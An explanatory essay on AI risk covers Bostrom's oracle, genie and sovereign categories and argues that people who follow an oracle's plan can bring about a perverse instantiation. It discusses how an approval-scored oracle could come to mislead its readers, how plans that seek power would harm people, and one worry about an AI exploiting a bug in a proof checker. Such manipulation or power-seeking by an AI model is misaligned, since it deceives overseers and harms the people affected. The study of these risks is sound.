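# Perverse instantiation by oracles: how following an AI's plan can cause catastrophe when the AI itself never acts

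## What are an oracle, a genie and a sovereign, and what is a perverse instantiation?

In writing about the risks of advanced AI, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or way to send messages on its own, and people decide what to do with its answers. Perverse instantiation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI achieving the goal people stated in a way that defeats what they meant by it. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a person who follows an oracle's plan can also bring about a perverse instantiation, although limiting an AI to answers might seem to remove that danger.

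### Four kinds of AI

In chapter 10 of the book, Bostrom sorts possible superintelligent systems into four kinds: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. A superintelligent system is one that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. Each kind would handle a request such as "cure this disease" differently.

An oracle treats the request as a question and returns a document, which might give the structure of a molecule, a way to make it and a dose. The document has no effect on the disease until a chemist makes the molecule, a regulator approves it and a doctor prescribes it. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle and an internet search engine as a very partial one, though he mostly uses the word for generally superintelligent systems. He also points out that an oracle that accepts open questions needs some way to rank the possible true answers. A cure has many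 true descriptions, from one sentence to ten thousand pages, and most of them are useless to the chemist.

A genie treats the same words as a command, carries it out, then waits for the next one. If told to cure the disease, it would make the drug, run the trials, ship the doses and stop. No person is involved between the command and the action unless the designers add a preview, a description of the expected results that the user has to confirm before the genie acts.

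A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives, without waiting for requests. With a mandate to improve human health, it might cure this disease and then another without anyone having mentioned either. Katja Grace (2014) remarked in *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group on the book, that an AI that worked in an office and never took over the world would also be a sovereign, although the name suggests vast power.

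Tool AI is software that calculates and displays options but isn't designed to pursue a goal. For the disease, it might rank ten thousand known compounds by their predicted effect and leave the researcher to sort, filter and choose. Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, traces the term to a 2012 article by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tools and oracles overlap because "oracle" describes how output leaves the system, while "tool" describes whether the system is designed to pursue a goal. Grace notes that an oracle could therefore be a tool, or it could be a goal-directed agent whose makers only let it answer. She suggests replacing the four categories with two scales, one for how far a system acts on its own preferences and one for how much say people continue to have in what it does.

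A reader in her group proposed everyday examples: calculators, search engines and decision-support systems as oracles; industrial robots and GPS driving assistants as genies; and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. The GPS assistant seems misplaced. The driver turns the wheel, so by Bostrom's definition the assistant is an oracle on a very narrow subject.

Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ much more in how their output reaches the world than in what they could bring about. A genie whose owner only ever commands it to answer questions is in effect an oracle. An oracle could give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or even write a genie's source code. Bostrom concludes that each kind permits different precautions, and he leaves open which is safest.

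### History of the oracle idea

*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, credits Bostrom with the name "Oracle AI". By December 2005 the idea was familiar on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, where Michael Wilson called it Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred" might be too strong. The rival proposal on the list was to build an AI that would remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Bostrom found it easier to specify the goal of answering a question under a few simple constraints. For example, the AI could be told to find the most accurate answer within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. People could then ask it for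 a cancer drug, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI safely.

Wilson also thought an oracle would be much easier to build than the other designs, but he called it a "tremendously dangerous" thing to have around. Nine years before Bostrom's book, he wrote that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action allows it to "optimise reality to the maximum degree permitted by using you as intermediary".

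The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, attacked a different part of the proposal. People who reinvent the oracle, he wrote, usually begin by supposing that an AI which only answers questions needs no goals. He replied that good answers are rare among all possible answers. To find one, the system has to decide what to learn, how to interpret it and which lines of thought to follow, which takes a powerful search directed at a target. He held that getting a system to do nothing except answer questions, in the way its programmers meant, was a hard technical problem, though he did not claim it was impossible. If he was right, limiting an AI to answering questions does not make the search behind its answers any less powerful.

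*Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), was the first long academic treatment of oracles. They defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) distinguished oracles from genies, which try to achieve their owners' wishes, and sovereign AIs, which act on their own goals. Bostrom's 2014 chapter kept those three names, defined the sovereign by its open-ended mandate, and added a fourth category, the tool.

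### Which kinds exist today

None of this needed a working system in 2005. Such systems now exist, in weaker forms, and the AI Agent Index (2025), whose latest edition came out in February 2026, gives a picture of 30 prominent ones. Twelve are chat agents, 13 are enterprise workflow platforms and five work mainly through a web browser, as Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported. The three groups differ in how much they do between one human instruction and the next:

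| Group | Autonomy level in the Index | What happens after an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat agents | 1–3 | A single action, then a wait for the next prompt |
| Browser agents | 4–5 | A whole sequence of actions, with little chance to step in |
| Enterprise agents | 1–2 during set-up, 3–5 once deployed | Automated workflows that outside events can start |

Bostrom's terms fit these products only roughly. A chat assistant that answers a question with a recipe or a business plan is working as an oracle. If it books a restaurant table and then waits for the next instruction, it is working as a genie. The same product may do both. Browser agents resemble genies on longer errands, since the user gives one instruction and the software visits the sites, fills in the forms and reports back. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) names OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity Comet, Microsoft Copilot Studio and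 ServiceNow AI Agents among the systems in the Index that can browse websites, start workflows or act inside company software. An enterprise agent that starts work when an email arrives, without a new command from a person, is closest to a sovereign, though its mandate is narrower than the broad one Bostrom describes.

Developers are increasingly building AI systems that act. The AI Agent Index lists 30 systems, 24 of which were released or received major agentic updates in 2024 and 2025. But the index covers only agents, so it doesn't measure how many people still use AI just for answers and then carry out the advice themselves.

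### Criterion, search and specification failure

In ordinary programming, a person works out the steps and the computer follows them. This doesn't work when nobody knows the steps. Bostrom describes the extreme form of the alternative, in which the programmer formally defines success and the software searches possible solutions until it finds one that meets the definition. A genie or a sovereign then carries out the solution, while an oracle reports it.

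The criterion is the measure of success, and the search is the process of generating and scoring candidates. Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle for a plan against an infectious disease, and the criterion is to minimize the number of recorded cases five years from now. A vaccination campaign scores 2,000 cases, strict quarantine scores 9,000, and closing every laboratory that tests for the disease scores zero, so the oracle reports the plan to close the laboratories. The software has not malfunctioned. It chose this plan because the ministry specified fewer recorded cases as the criterion, although it wanted fewer sick people.

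A gap between what the criterion rewards and what its designers wanted is a specification failure. Programmers know the problem well, and Armstrong mentions the many examples of tightly written code that does exactly what somebody wrote and not what they intended. Let C(p) be the score that the criterion gives to a plan p, and V(p) the plan's worth to the people who asked. The search returns the plan with the highest C(p), or in some designs the first plan whose C(p) passes a threshold. V(p) does not affect the choice. A specification failure exists wherever C and V rank plans differently, and a perverse instantiation occurs when somebody or something carries out a plan with a high C and a very low V. A specification failure can go years without doing harm, as long as the search never reaches a plan on which C and V disagree badly.

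### The smile example

Bostrom introduced perverse instantiation in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, using examples of goals that sound kind. The first is "Make us smile", which makes people think of jokes. A superintelligence with that final goal could instead paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a constant beaming smile. It would prefer this option because it achieves the goal more fully than any joke.

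The programmers could rule out that method by changing the goal to "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The AI then stimulates the part of the brain's motor cortex that controls those muscles, which produces the same smiles. The programmers might next aim for happiness itself instead of an outward sign of it. Bostrom assumes, for the sake of argument, that they can define happiness in code. Given the goal "Make us happy", the AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. If the aim is as much pleasure as possible, an AI might pursue it more efficiently by copying human minds onto computers, giving each copy the digital equivalent of a drug, recording one minute of ecstasy and replaying it for ever on fast machines.

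Each repair to the goal rules out one perverse instantiation but leaves others for the AI to find. Bostrom concludes that failing to think of a perverse instantiation is poor evidence that none exists, since the AI would be better at finding them than its makers. His examples are very short goals that he picked himself, so they show that patching a goal can fail, but not how often it would fail for a long, carefully written goal.

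John Danaher (2014), writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains why the gaps are hard to see in advance. People share many filters, some inborn and some learned, that keep most ways of achieving a goal from coming to mind. Nobody adds "and do not paralyse anyone" to a request for smiles, because no human listener needs it. A search that lacks these filters does not rule out paralysis. The result is perverse only by human standards, and an AI can produce it without malice. The pattern is far older than computers. Grace, in *Superintelligence 12*, points to King Midas, the genies of folklore and "With Folded Hands", a 1947 story that applied it to machines.

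Bostrom distinguishes perverse instantiation from infrastructure profusion, in which the harm comes from the means used to reach the goal. An AI that has to make as many paperclips as possible may bury the world in paperclips, which is a perverse instantiation, or cover it with paperclip factories, which is infrastructure profusion. Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special form of perverse instantiation. The distinction matters little for a plan that a person is about to carry out, because building the factories would be one of the plan's steps.

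Readers of the smile example often object that such a clever machine would surely know what people meant. Bostrom agrees that it might, but argues that its final goal would still be the one in the code, so knowing the programmers' intention would not in itself give it a reason to follow that intention. A commenter in Grace's reading group was not persuaded. He argued that no perverse reading is left if the AI is told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. He added that an AI that could not understand those restrictions would not understand "make ten paperclips" either.

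The objection has become stronger since 2014. Chat assistants take instructions in ordinary language, and one asked how to make people smile will suggest jokes and compliments. But the objection applies only where the system chooses among plans using its understanding of the user's intention. An oracle that ranks drug designs or traffic schemes by a numerical score still has the problem Bostrom described, even if it understands English well, because the score determines which plan it reports.

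## How does a plan do harm when a person, not the AI, carries it out?

Bostrom writes in chapter 10, in the part on tool AI, that a very powerful search may find a solution nobody intended. A genie or a sovereign would carry it out directly. An oracle "merely reports the solution", but the user may then follow the plan or build the technology it describes. This can cause a perverse instantiation, "just as if the AI had implemented the solution itself". Bostrom assumes that all else goes well, so the harm doesn't require the oracle to escape, lie or do anything except answer.

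### From the request to the result

A health office in a district with malaria might ask an oracle for the plan that will bring the largest percentage fall in recorded malaria cases within three years. The criterion C(p) is the fall the oracle predicts for plan p. V(p) is the plan's worth to the office, measured in points, where one point is the worth of a one per cent fall in actual malaria with no side effects. The numbers are illustrative.

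| Plan | C: predicted fall in recorded cases (%) | V: worth to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets for every household | 45 | +45 |
| Drug campaign | 60 | +60 |
| Closing the clinics that test for malaria | 85 | −30 |
| Draining every wetland | 92 | −200 |

Bed nets and drugs reduce recorded cases by making fewer people ill, so C and V agree. Closing the clinics reduces recorded cases because nobody tests the sick, who also go untreated. Draining the wetlands does reduce malaria, since the mosquitoes that carry it breed in standing water. But the district also loses its fish, wells and flood protection, which the office cares about far more than the extra fall in cases.

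The harm starts with the wording of the request. Before the search can run, a person or a program has to turn the official's sentence into a criterion, which leaves out anything the official took for granted unless somebody adds it. Here it leaves out the fish and the wells. The search then returns the plan with the highest C, draining the wetlands, which scores 92. The oracle's report describes where to dig the channels, how many pumps to buy and how large a fall in cases to expect. The office signs the contracts and engineers start digging. Three years later, recorded cases are down by 92%, as the oracle predicted, and the district is 200 points worse off than if nobody had asked the oracle.

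The oracle only picked one plan out of four. The office supplied the money, the legal authority and the labour to carry it out. A genie would have had to obtain these itself, but with the same criterion and the same search, it would have picked the same plan and dried out the wetlands just as much.

Suppose an official spots the fault and forbids draining wetlands. The search then returns the highest-scoring of the three remaining plans, which is to close the clinics and is worth −30 to the office. The official has to ban that plan too before the oracle reports the drug campaign, which is worth +60 and was always the best plan for the office. An official who saw the problem with the wetlands plan but not with the clinic plan would accept the clinic closures.

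Two bans are enough here because the list has four entries. A longer list would be much harder to clean up, as Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) explains with the request "prevent human suffering". People tend to imagine a short list that includes killing everyone and curing all diseases, from which any reader would choose the cure. Armstrong expects something more like separate entries for killing everyone with plagues, nuclear weapons and nanobots, followed by many ways to lobotomize everyone. The good plans might not appear at all. The health office would have the same trouble on a smaller scale, because a ban on draining every wetland still permits a plan to drain all but one, which might score 91. Armstrong grants that even a terrible list is useful, since it shows people what the AI has misunderstood. After a few rounds of correction, an acceptable plan may come near the top,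 provided that people can understand the entries and read them safely.

The office could instead fix the criterion. If it asks for the largest fall in actual infections, closing the clinics scores below zero, because more people fall ill. But draining the wetlands still scores about 92, because it does reduce infections and the criterion doesn't measure any of the harm it causes.

Asking for a target instead of a maximum doesn't help much either, and Bostrom treats the two cases as essentially the same. If the office asks for any plan that cuts recorded cases by at least 50%, three of the four plans qualify, and the oracle reports whichever one its search reaches first. At 80%, only the two harmful plans qualify.

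### The last line of the program

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued about this kind of system in a long exchange of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at ten per cent or more. Karnofsky was trying to judge the work of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group on AI risk, and he doubted that an AI which only made suggestions would need that work. He imagined a far more capable relative of Google Maps and wrote out its program. With simpler names for its parts, it runs roughly like this:

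```
criterion = interpret(user_request)
best_score = minus infinity
for each plan in possible_plans:
    result = predict(plan, data)
    score = criterion(result)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_plan = plan
report(best_plan)
```

The opening line turns the user's words into a criterion. The loop predicts the result of each possible plan from a fixed set of data and scores the prediction. If the score beats the best so far, the program keeps that plan in place of the earlier one. When the loop finishes, the program displays the plan it kept, step by step, with predictions for different dates and assumptions.

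An agent's program could be identical to the oracle's except for its last line, which would read `execute(best_plan)` instead of `report(best_plan)`. One contributor to the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* wrote that as long as planning is separate from what follows it, anyone can convert a tool into an agent by replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan". In the health office's case, `best_plan` already contains the drainage scheme before either program reaches that line. Using `report` means that people do the digging and have a chance to refuse, but it doesn't change which plan the program chooses.

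Tallinn pointed out that somebody could easily turn an oracle's advice into action with a trivial "master program" that asks for the best action, carries it out and asks again. His example was a loop that keeps requesting the best data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. Karnofsky thought that no reasonable person would find it easy or tempting to connect Google Maps to a car in this way. Judging by the products in the AI Agent Index, many companies have since found such connections both easy and tempting. A person can also do the master program's job by hand, by carrying out each answer as it arrives without weighing it.

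The loop in the middle is more complicated than it looks. Yudkowsky reprinted the program in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) and listed four things nobody had explained: how it understands what the user wants, how it predicts the results of actions, how it finds a good plan without checking every possible one, and how it explains that plan to the user. He noted that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but it took about thirty years of mathematics and programming to produce a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and even that method doesn't always find the shortest solution. A general planner faces much harder problems, so it will report a plan that scores well and that its particular search method can easily find.

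The plan the health office gets therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as the criterion. A weak search might never find the plans to drain every wetland or close the clinics, and would return the drug campaign instead. The office would then get a good plan from a bad criterion, and might keep using that criterion until somebody installed a better search.

Tallinn and Bostrom also saw a danger in the search itself, because it has to run on real machines. Tallinn worried that an oracle might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to answer a hard question. Bostrom described software whose plan for conducting its search begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it. In that case the AI itself acts, whatever its designers intended, and does harm before it reports anything. Karnofsky's remedy was to keep the data fixed and have the program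 explain why more would be useful, so that people could decide whether to collect it. That seems a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help in the malaria example, because a search on one sealed computer with fixed data would still return the wetlands plan.

### Karnofsky's case for the tool

Karnofsky developed the argument in his 2012 article, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post from the same year, reprints the part about tools. His example is Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky wrote that the route is there "for me to consider, use and export or discard as I wish", and he thought a much more intelligent program could work the same way.

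He also argued that such a program has no reason to trick anyone. Its instructions are to calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data, and then to summarize the calculation clearly, including the expected results along the way and the other actions that scored well. Neither instruction is to make the quantity large in the real world, so in his view it is a category error to describe the program as "wanting" something. He distinguished it from the oracles he had seen other writers describe, which were AIs with goals of their own that people hoped to keep in a box or make helpful by careful design.

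This is a good argument against trickery, but it doesn't apply to the malaria example, where the oracle tricks nobody. Karnofsky himself allows that a tool may "misinterpret" a question, score the options poorly and rank the wrong one first. A person then only has to follow that plan for a perverse instantiation to occur.

Karnofsky and Tallinn had already disagreed about this in 2011. Tallinn warned that somebody who used an oracle to take over the world might destroy it by accident, through a bug in the master program or an ambiguity in the question. Karnofsky replied that the familiar worry about badly worded wishes applies to an AI built to bring about an outcome, whereas the AI he had in mind was "simply designed to report". He expected it to be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user but safe with a well-meaning one, especially one who let other people act as a check.

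The health office loses 200 points if it follows the report, even though it means well. Karnofsky would presumably answer that the office wouldn't follow it. An official would see a map with no wetlands, change the settings and ask again, as a driver does when the suggested route goes the wrong way. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depends on how often readers catch such faults in plans that are much longer and stranger than a driving route.

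He could also have replied that the line in his program that interprets the request is supposed to do so as well as a person would. A human planner given the malaria request probably wouldn't propose draining every wetland, or would at least check first. If the line worked as he described, C and V would rank the plans in nearly the same order, and the specification failure would be gone before the search began. But the safety would then come from interpreting the request correctly. An agent that started with the same line would be equally safe from this failure, so choosing `report` over `execute` would add no protection against it.

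Karnofsky later changed part of his view. In 2016, writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization he then led, he recalled having guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about how to give AI the right values. He had thought the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for such a reason. He dropped the guess as he got to know the field better. This changed his view of what experts were thinking, but it doesn't settle whether his argument about tools is correct.

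Some harmful plans fail because a person has to carry them out. Armstrong imagines a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the population. An agent could simply start with the first name. People following the steps from a report would become suspicious after a death or two, even if the report had obscured their purpose. Similarly, the health office might stop digging when the first villages complained about dry wells, and lose three wetlands instead of thirty. Bostrom's case, in which a user builds a technology, can leave fewer chances to stop. If the office had asked for an organism that spreads by itself and wipes out mosquitoes, it would decide only once whether to release the organism, and nobody could stop it once it had begun to spread.

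### Error, misuse and deception

An oracle can also do harm by being wrong. Suppose it predicts that bed nets will cut cases by 95%, which gives them the highest score. The office hands them out, and cases fall by only 45%. Anyone who compares the forecast with the records can see the mistake, and the district is still better off. The wetlands plan ruins the district even though its forecast comes true. A more accurate oracle would not have overrated the nets, so the office would have chosen the wetlands plan.

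The answer about the wetlands was correct. The office asked which plan would reduce recorded cases the most, and draining every wetland would do that. A correct answer to a badly posed question is the pure case of perverse instantiation by an oracle, because it can happen even when the oracle makes no mistakes and everyone involved is honest.

Misuse depends on what the user wants. A dishonest official who wants to look successful before an election might ask for a plan that minimizes recorded cases without doing anything as visible as draining wetlands. The oracle proposes closing the clinics, and the official closes them. People suffer, but this is not a perverse instantiation, because the criterion matches the official's intention. It would be one if an honest official made the same request and followed the same plan. A rule about who may consult the oracle could stop the dishonest official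 but not the honest one.

Bostrom warns that people could misuse an oracle even if it works exactly as intended. He writes that a superintelligent oracle could give its operator overwhelming power, and that restricting it to one authorized person wouldn't help if that person became corrupt or gave in to blackmail. Karnofsky shared this fear. In his emails to Tallinn, he imagined an owner who asks for superweapons and uses them to take control of the world. He considered this disaster much more likely than a program running out of control.

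A deceptive oracle chooses its answers for their effect on the reader. Bostrom considers one that subtly manipulates people to advance a hidden agenda. As a safeguard, he suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them give it. Oracles that cannot communicate would find it hard to settle on the same lie, while the truth is an obvious point of agreement. This might expose a liar, but five honest oracles with the health office's criterion would all report the wetlands. Bostrom acknowledges that comparing oracles gives no protection when they all share the same faulty specification.

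A small change in the program can turn an honest oracle into a manipulative one. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that the prediction step is ambiguous, since it could predict what happens if people carry out the plan or what happens if the program displays it. Under the first reading, the plan to drain the wetlands scores 92, and the oracle reports it whether or not anyone will agree to it. Under the second, the score also depends on how readers react. If the office would approve an honest description of the drainage plan one time in ten, the plan's expected score is 0.1 × 92 = 9.2. Closing the clinics, with one chance in five of approval, scores 17. The office would always approve the drug campaign, so it still scores 60 and becomes the plan the oracle reports.

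So far the change has helped. A commenter on Armstrong's post made the same point about a plan to kill all humans, which would score badly because the operators would reject it. But the search can now vary the description as well as the plan. If the oracle describes the drainage plan as "modern water management" and leaves out the dry wells, the office might approve it nine times in ten. The plan's expected score would then be 0.9 × 92 = 82.8, higher than the drug campaign's. The search would select the misleading description because it scores higher, even though nobody gave the oracle a hidden agenda or told it to lie.

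Armstrong's worry about summaries has the same source. He writes that if a good summary is one that people in the future will agree was good, a plan to kill everyone might top the list under the summary "cure all humans". Yudkowsky repeats an example from another commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which the answer itself does the harm and there is no plan for the user to inspect. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

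Designers can in principle avoid this kind of manipulation by having the oracle score each plan as if people were going to carry it out, then describe the highest-scoring plan accurately, however readers will react to it. Karnofsky proposed something close to this. Given the health office's criterion, such an oracle would accurately describe how to drain every wetland in the district.

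## Why would a search for a plan that works find one that harms?

The health office's criterion left things out, so a better question might have spared the district. Some writers on AI risk think a better question won't be enough when the goal is very ambitious. They argue that most plans that would achieve such a goal are harmful. If they are right, a search for a plan that works will probably return one that does harm, whether an AI or a person carries it out.

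### Harm in the plan itself

Yudkowsky warned in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a superintelligence will look for causal routes to its goal other than the ones people had in mind. A person planning something usually pictures one chain of events, with everything working as it normally does. That is enough for a simple task like boiling a kettle, but a strong search covers many more chains, including some that no person would think of.

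Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* applies this idea to an oracle. It is a dialogue based on a conversation between Raemon, a LessWrong writer, and John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Wentworth's character asks Raemon's to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and using consequentialism, which here means choosing actions because their predicted results lead to the goal. Consequentialism is fairly simple to describe, whereas human values are very complicated, so most of these plans acquire resources in ways that are bad for people. Nobody has yet chosen a plan or carried one out, but even an honest oracle would have to find its answer on this list.

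Raemon's character suggests that a careful researcher could read the plans and refuse the unfriendly ones, but adds that the researcher might not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly and might have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth's character agrees. He thinks the good plans are a tiny part of an exponentially long list, while people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

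Rob Bensinger turned the claim into a thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). Suppose somebody draws a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with each plan's odds depending on its length. They know only that the plan would achieve some feat far beyond present technology, such as running a copy of a human brain at high speed on a computer, and they press a button that carries it out. Bensinger thinks this would very probably kill everyone.

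He gives three reasons. A plan that achieves such a feat has to produce enough knowledge and technology along the way to do many other dangerous things. It is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. People count as both resources and threats, since they are made of useful matter, depend on food, water and air that the plan could use, and might build a rival AI.

Put together, the argument has five premises:

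1. A search strong enough to solve a very hard problem will consider routes that its users did not think of.
2. Most plans that would solve such a problem gather resources and remove obstacles on a large scale.
3. Most ways of doing that harm people, because a plan needs many extra conditions to spare everything people value.
4. The search picks from the working plans in roughly the way a random draw would, so it probably picks a harmful one.
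5. People carry out the plan without noticing the harm or removing it.

If all five are true, following the plan leads to disaster even if the oracle has no wishes of its own and never acts.

### How hard goals lead to harm

Premise 1 has the best support. Search programs have often satisfied a badly chosen criterion in ways that surprised their programmers. But an unexpected plan can also be a good one, so this premise only shows that users can't list the possible plans in advance.

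Premise 2, about resources, depends on how hard the task is given the resources people already have. A commenter on Raemon's dialogue described a choice between solving a problem directly, with existing resources and methods known to be safe, and seeking power first. Someone who already has enough resources and can see a solution has no reason to look further. The commenter thought people would rarely be in that position for anything really worth doing. That may be too pessimistic, because "acquiring resources" covers applying for a grant as well as seizing every laboratory on Earth. The premise holds only if large-scale acquisition is common among the plans that work, and neither Raemon nor Bensinger shows how common it is.

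The case for premise 3 relies on careful plans being longer. A common way to weight plans by length is to halve a plan's chance of being drawn for every extra bit, or binary digit, in its description. Suppose two plans against malaria are identical, except that one has 20 more bits of instructions for protecting the wells. The careful plan is then about a million (2^20) times less likely to be drawn. Protecting everything else people care about would take far more than 20 bits, so careful plans would very rarely be drawn.

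This calculation assumes that the plan has to spell out everything. Bensinger's plan does, because pressing a button carries it out. An oracle writes for people, who fill in much of what the text leaves out. Doctors given the step "test this compound in patients" already know to ask for consent and to stop if patients fall ill, so those conditions add no length to the plan. Harmful plans could therefore be a much smaller share of plans written for people than of plans carried out automatically.

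People can only add what is missing if they understand the plan's steps. In Shah and Yudkowsky (2021), an online discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that builds nanomachinery by sending megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place. No human could check what all the instructions were for, so a technician who ran them would be doing much the same as pressing Bensinger's button.

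### Where does the argument begin to hold?

In reply to Raemon, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with each of the tasks below and asked whether the argument still worked.

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| Beat a grandmaster at chess | Clearly fails |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely fails |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails |
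| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the United States | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | Holds, for the sake of discussion |

The argument has the same structure for every task. Since it fails for chess, Ngo asked what makes curing cancer different. His question was about whether the AI itself would be dangerous, as well as its plan. He conceded that a search for an oracle clever enough to plan the conquest of the galaxy would very likely produce an AI with dangerous goals of its own. But for tasks between chess and conquering the galaxy, he saw no proof that the first AI able to do them would have such goals.

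Some commenters thought that even chess was unsafe. One imagined an oracle that planned to win a match by having someone ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid had gone. The grandmaster would realize that somebody knew about his affair and lose on purpose. Ordinary chess programs never propose this because they search only through positions on the board. Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful search would be dangerous with almost any task. But he was interested in what people could do safely with an AI they could actually build, and he thought a system could do a task very well without using every available means.

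Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and building a billion-dollar company is hard and involves extensive contact with the world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times as much, and nobody in the exchange had a measurement that could settle the question.

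### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

One of Ngo's tasks, proving the Riemann hypothesis, is now done. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had worked on it for more than 150 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to a promising starting point and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he published only a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He says he hasn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

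This supports premise 1. The argument requires a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X, where X is the length of the sum under study, and Alpöge expects this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". A strong search had found a harmless route that an expert user did not have in mind.

It harmed nobody largely because the criterion almost matched the intention. Mathematicians wanted a valid proof of one exact statement, which software can check. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof has 17 million lines, and dozens of people compiled it successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself.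 In the notation used for the health office, a proof that passes has both a high C and a high V, even if no person has read it.

The proof also supports Ngo's view of the order in which abilities can arrive, since AI has done this mathematics before being able to take over the world. In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, he noted that humans took over the world without having solved the Riemann hypothesis. He hoped that the first AI systems to do groundbreaking science would be comparatively bad at taking over the world, because they would be trained for other things.

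But the proof hardly tests premises 2 and 3, because a proof doesn't need laboratories, money or anyone's cooperation to be valid. Yudkowsky had also said in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) that his model of intelligence did not rule out a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't an agent. He and Ngo discussed three differences that would make science more dangerous than proving theorems. People have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a machine can check a proof. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it often has to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. Ngo replied that contact with the world comes in degrees, and that studying data from a particle collider involves far less of it than piloting a body. A cure for cancer would probably involve all three differences.

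The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a worry that an AI might exploit a bug in a checker instead of writing a proof, though he had never seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. In response, he built a checker with its own proof of correctness. Nobody has a similar checker for a cancer plan, which would require a formal statement of everything the plan must leave unharmed.

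Claude's earlier attempt at the hypothesis, in August 2026, failed. Anthropic reported that it produced a lesser theorem as a by-product, and that Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work. The failed search still returned something modest and useful. A search for an ambitious plan in the physical world could presumably do the same, but Bensinger's thought experiment includes only plans that succeed.

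Yudkowsky took the November proof as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, searches will become strongest where success is easy to measure, as with a fall in recorded malaria cases, rather than where it is hard to measure, as with preserving the worth of a wetland.

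### Are a trained model's plans like random ones?

Developers build oracles by training them, not by drawing plans at random. Today's language models first learn to predict text, including many plans that people wrote. Developers then train them further on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, or on approval, such as which of two answers a person prefers. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about what this training produces.

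Learning from human plans makes a model much less likely to propose a harmful plan. Suppose a million plans would cure a disease, and 999,000 of them would do serious harm. A random draw picks a harmful plan 99.9% of the time. A model that has learned from human plans might be 10,000 times as likely to propose any given harmless plan as any given harmful one. If each harmful plan has a weight of 1, the harmful plans have a total weight of 999,000 and the 1,000 harmless plans have a total weight of 10 million, so the chance of a harmful proposal falls to about 9%. Some researchers want to make oracles safer by drawing on ordinary plans in this way.

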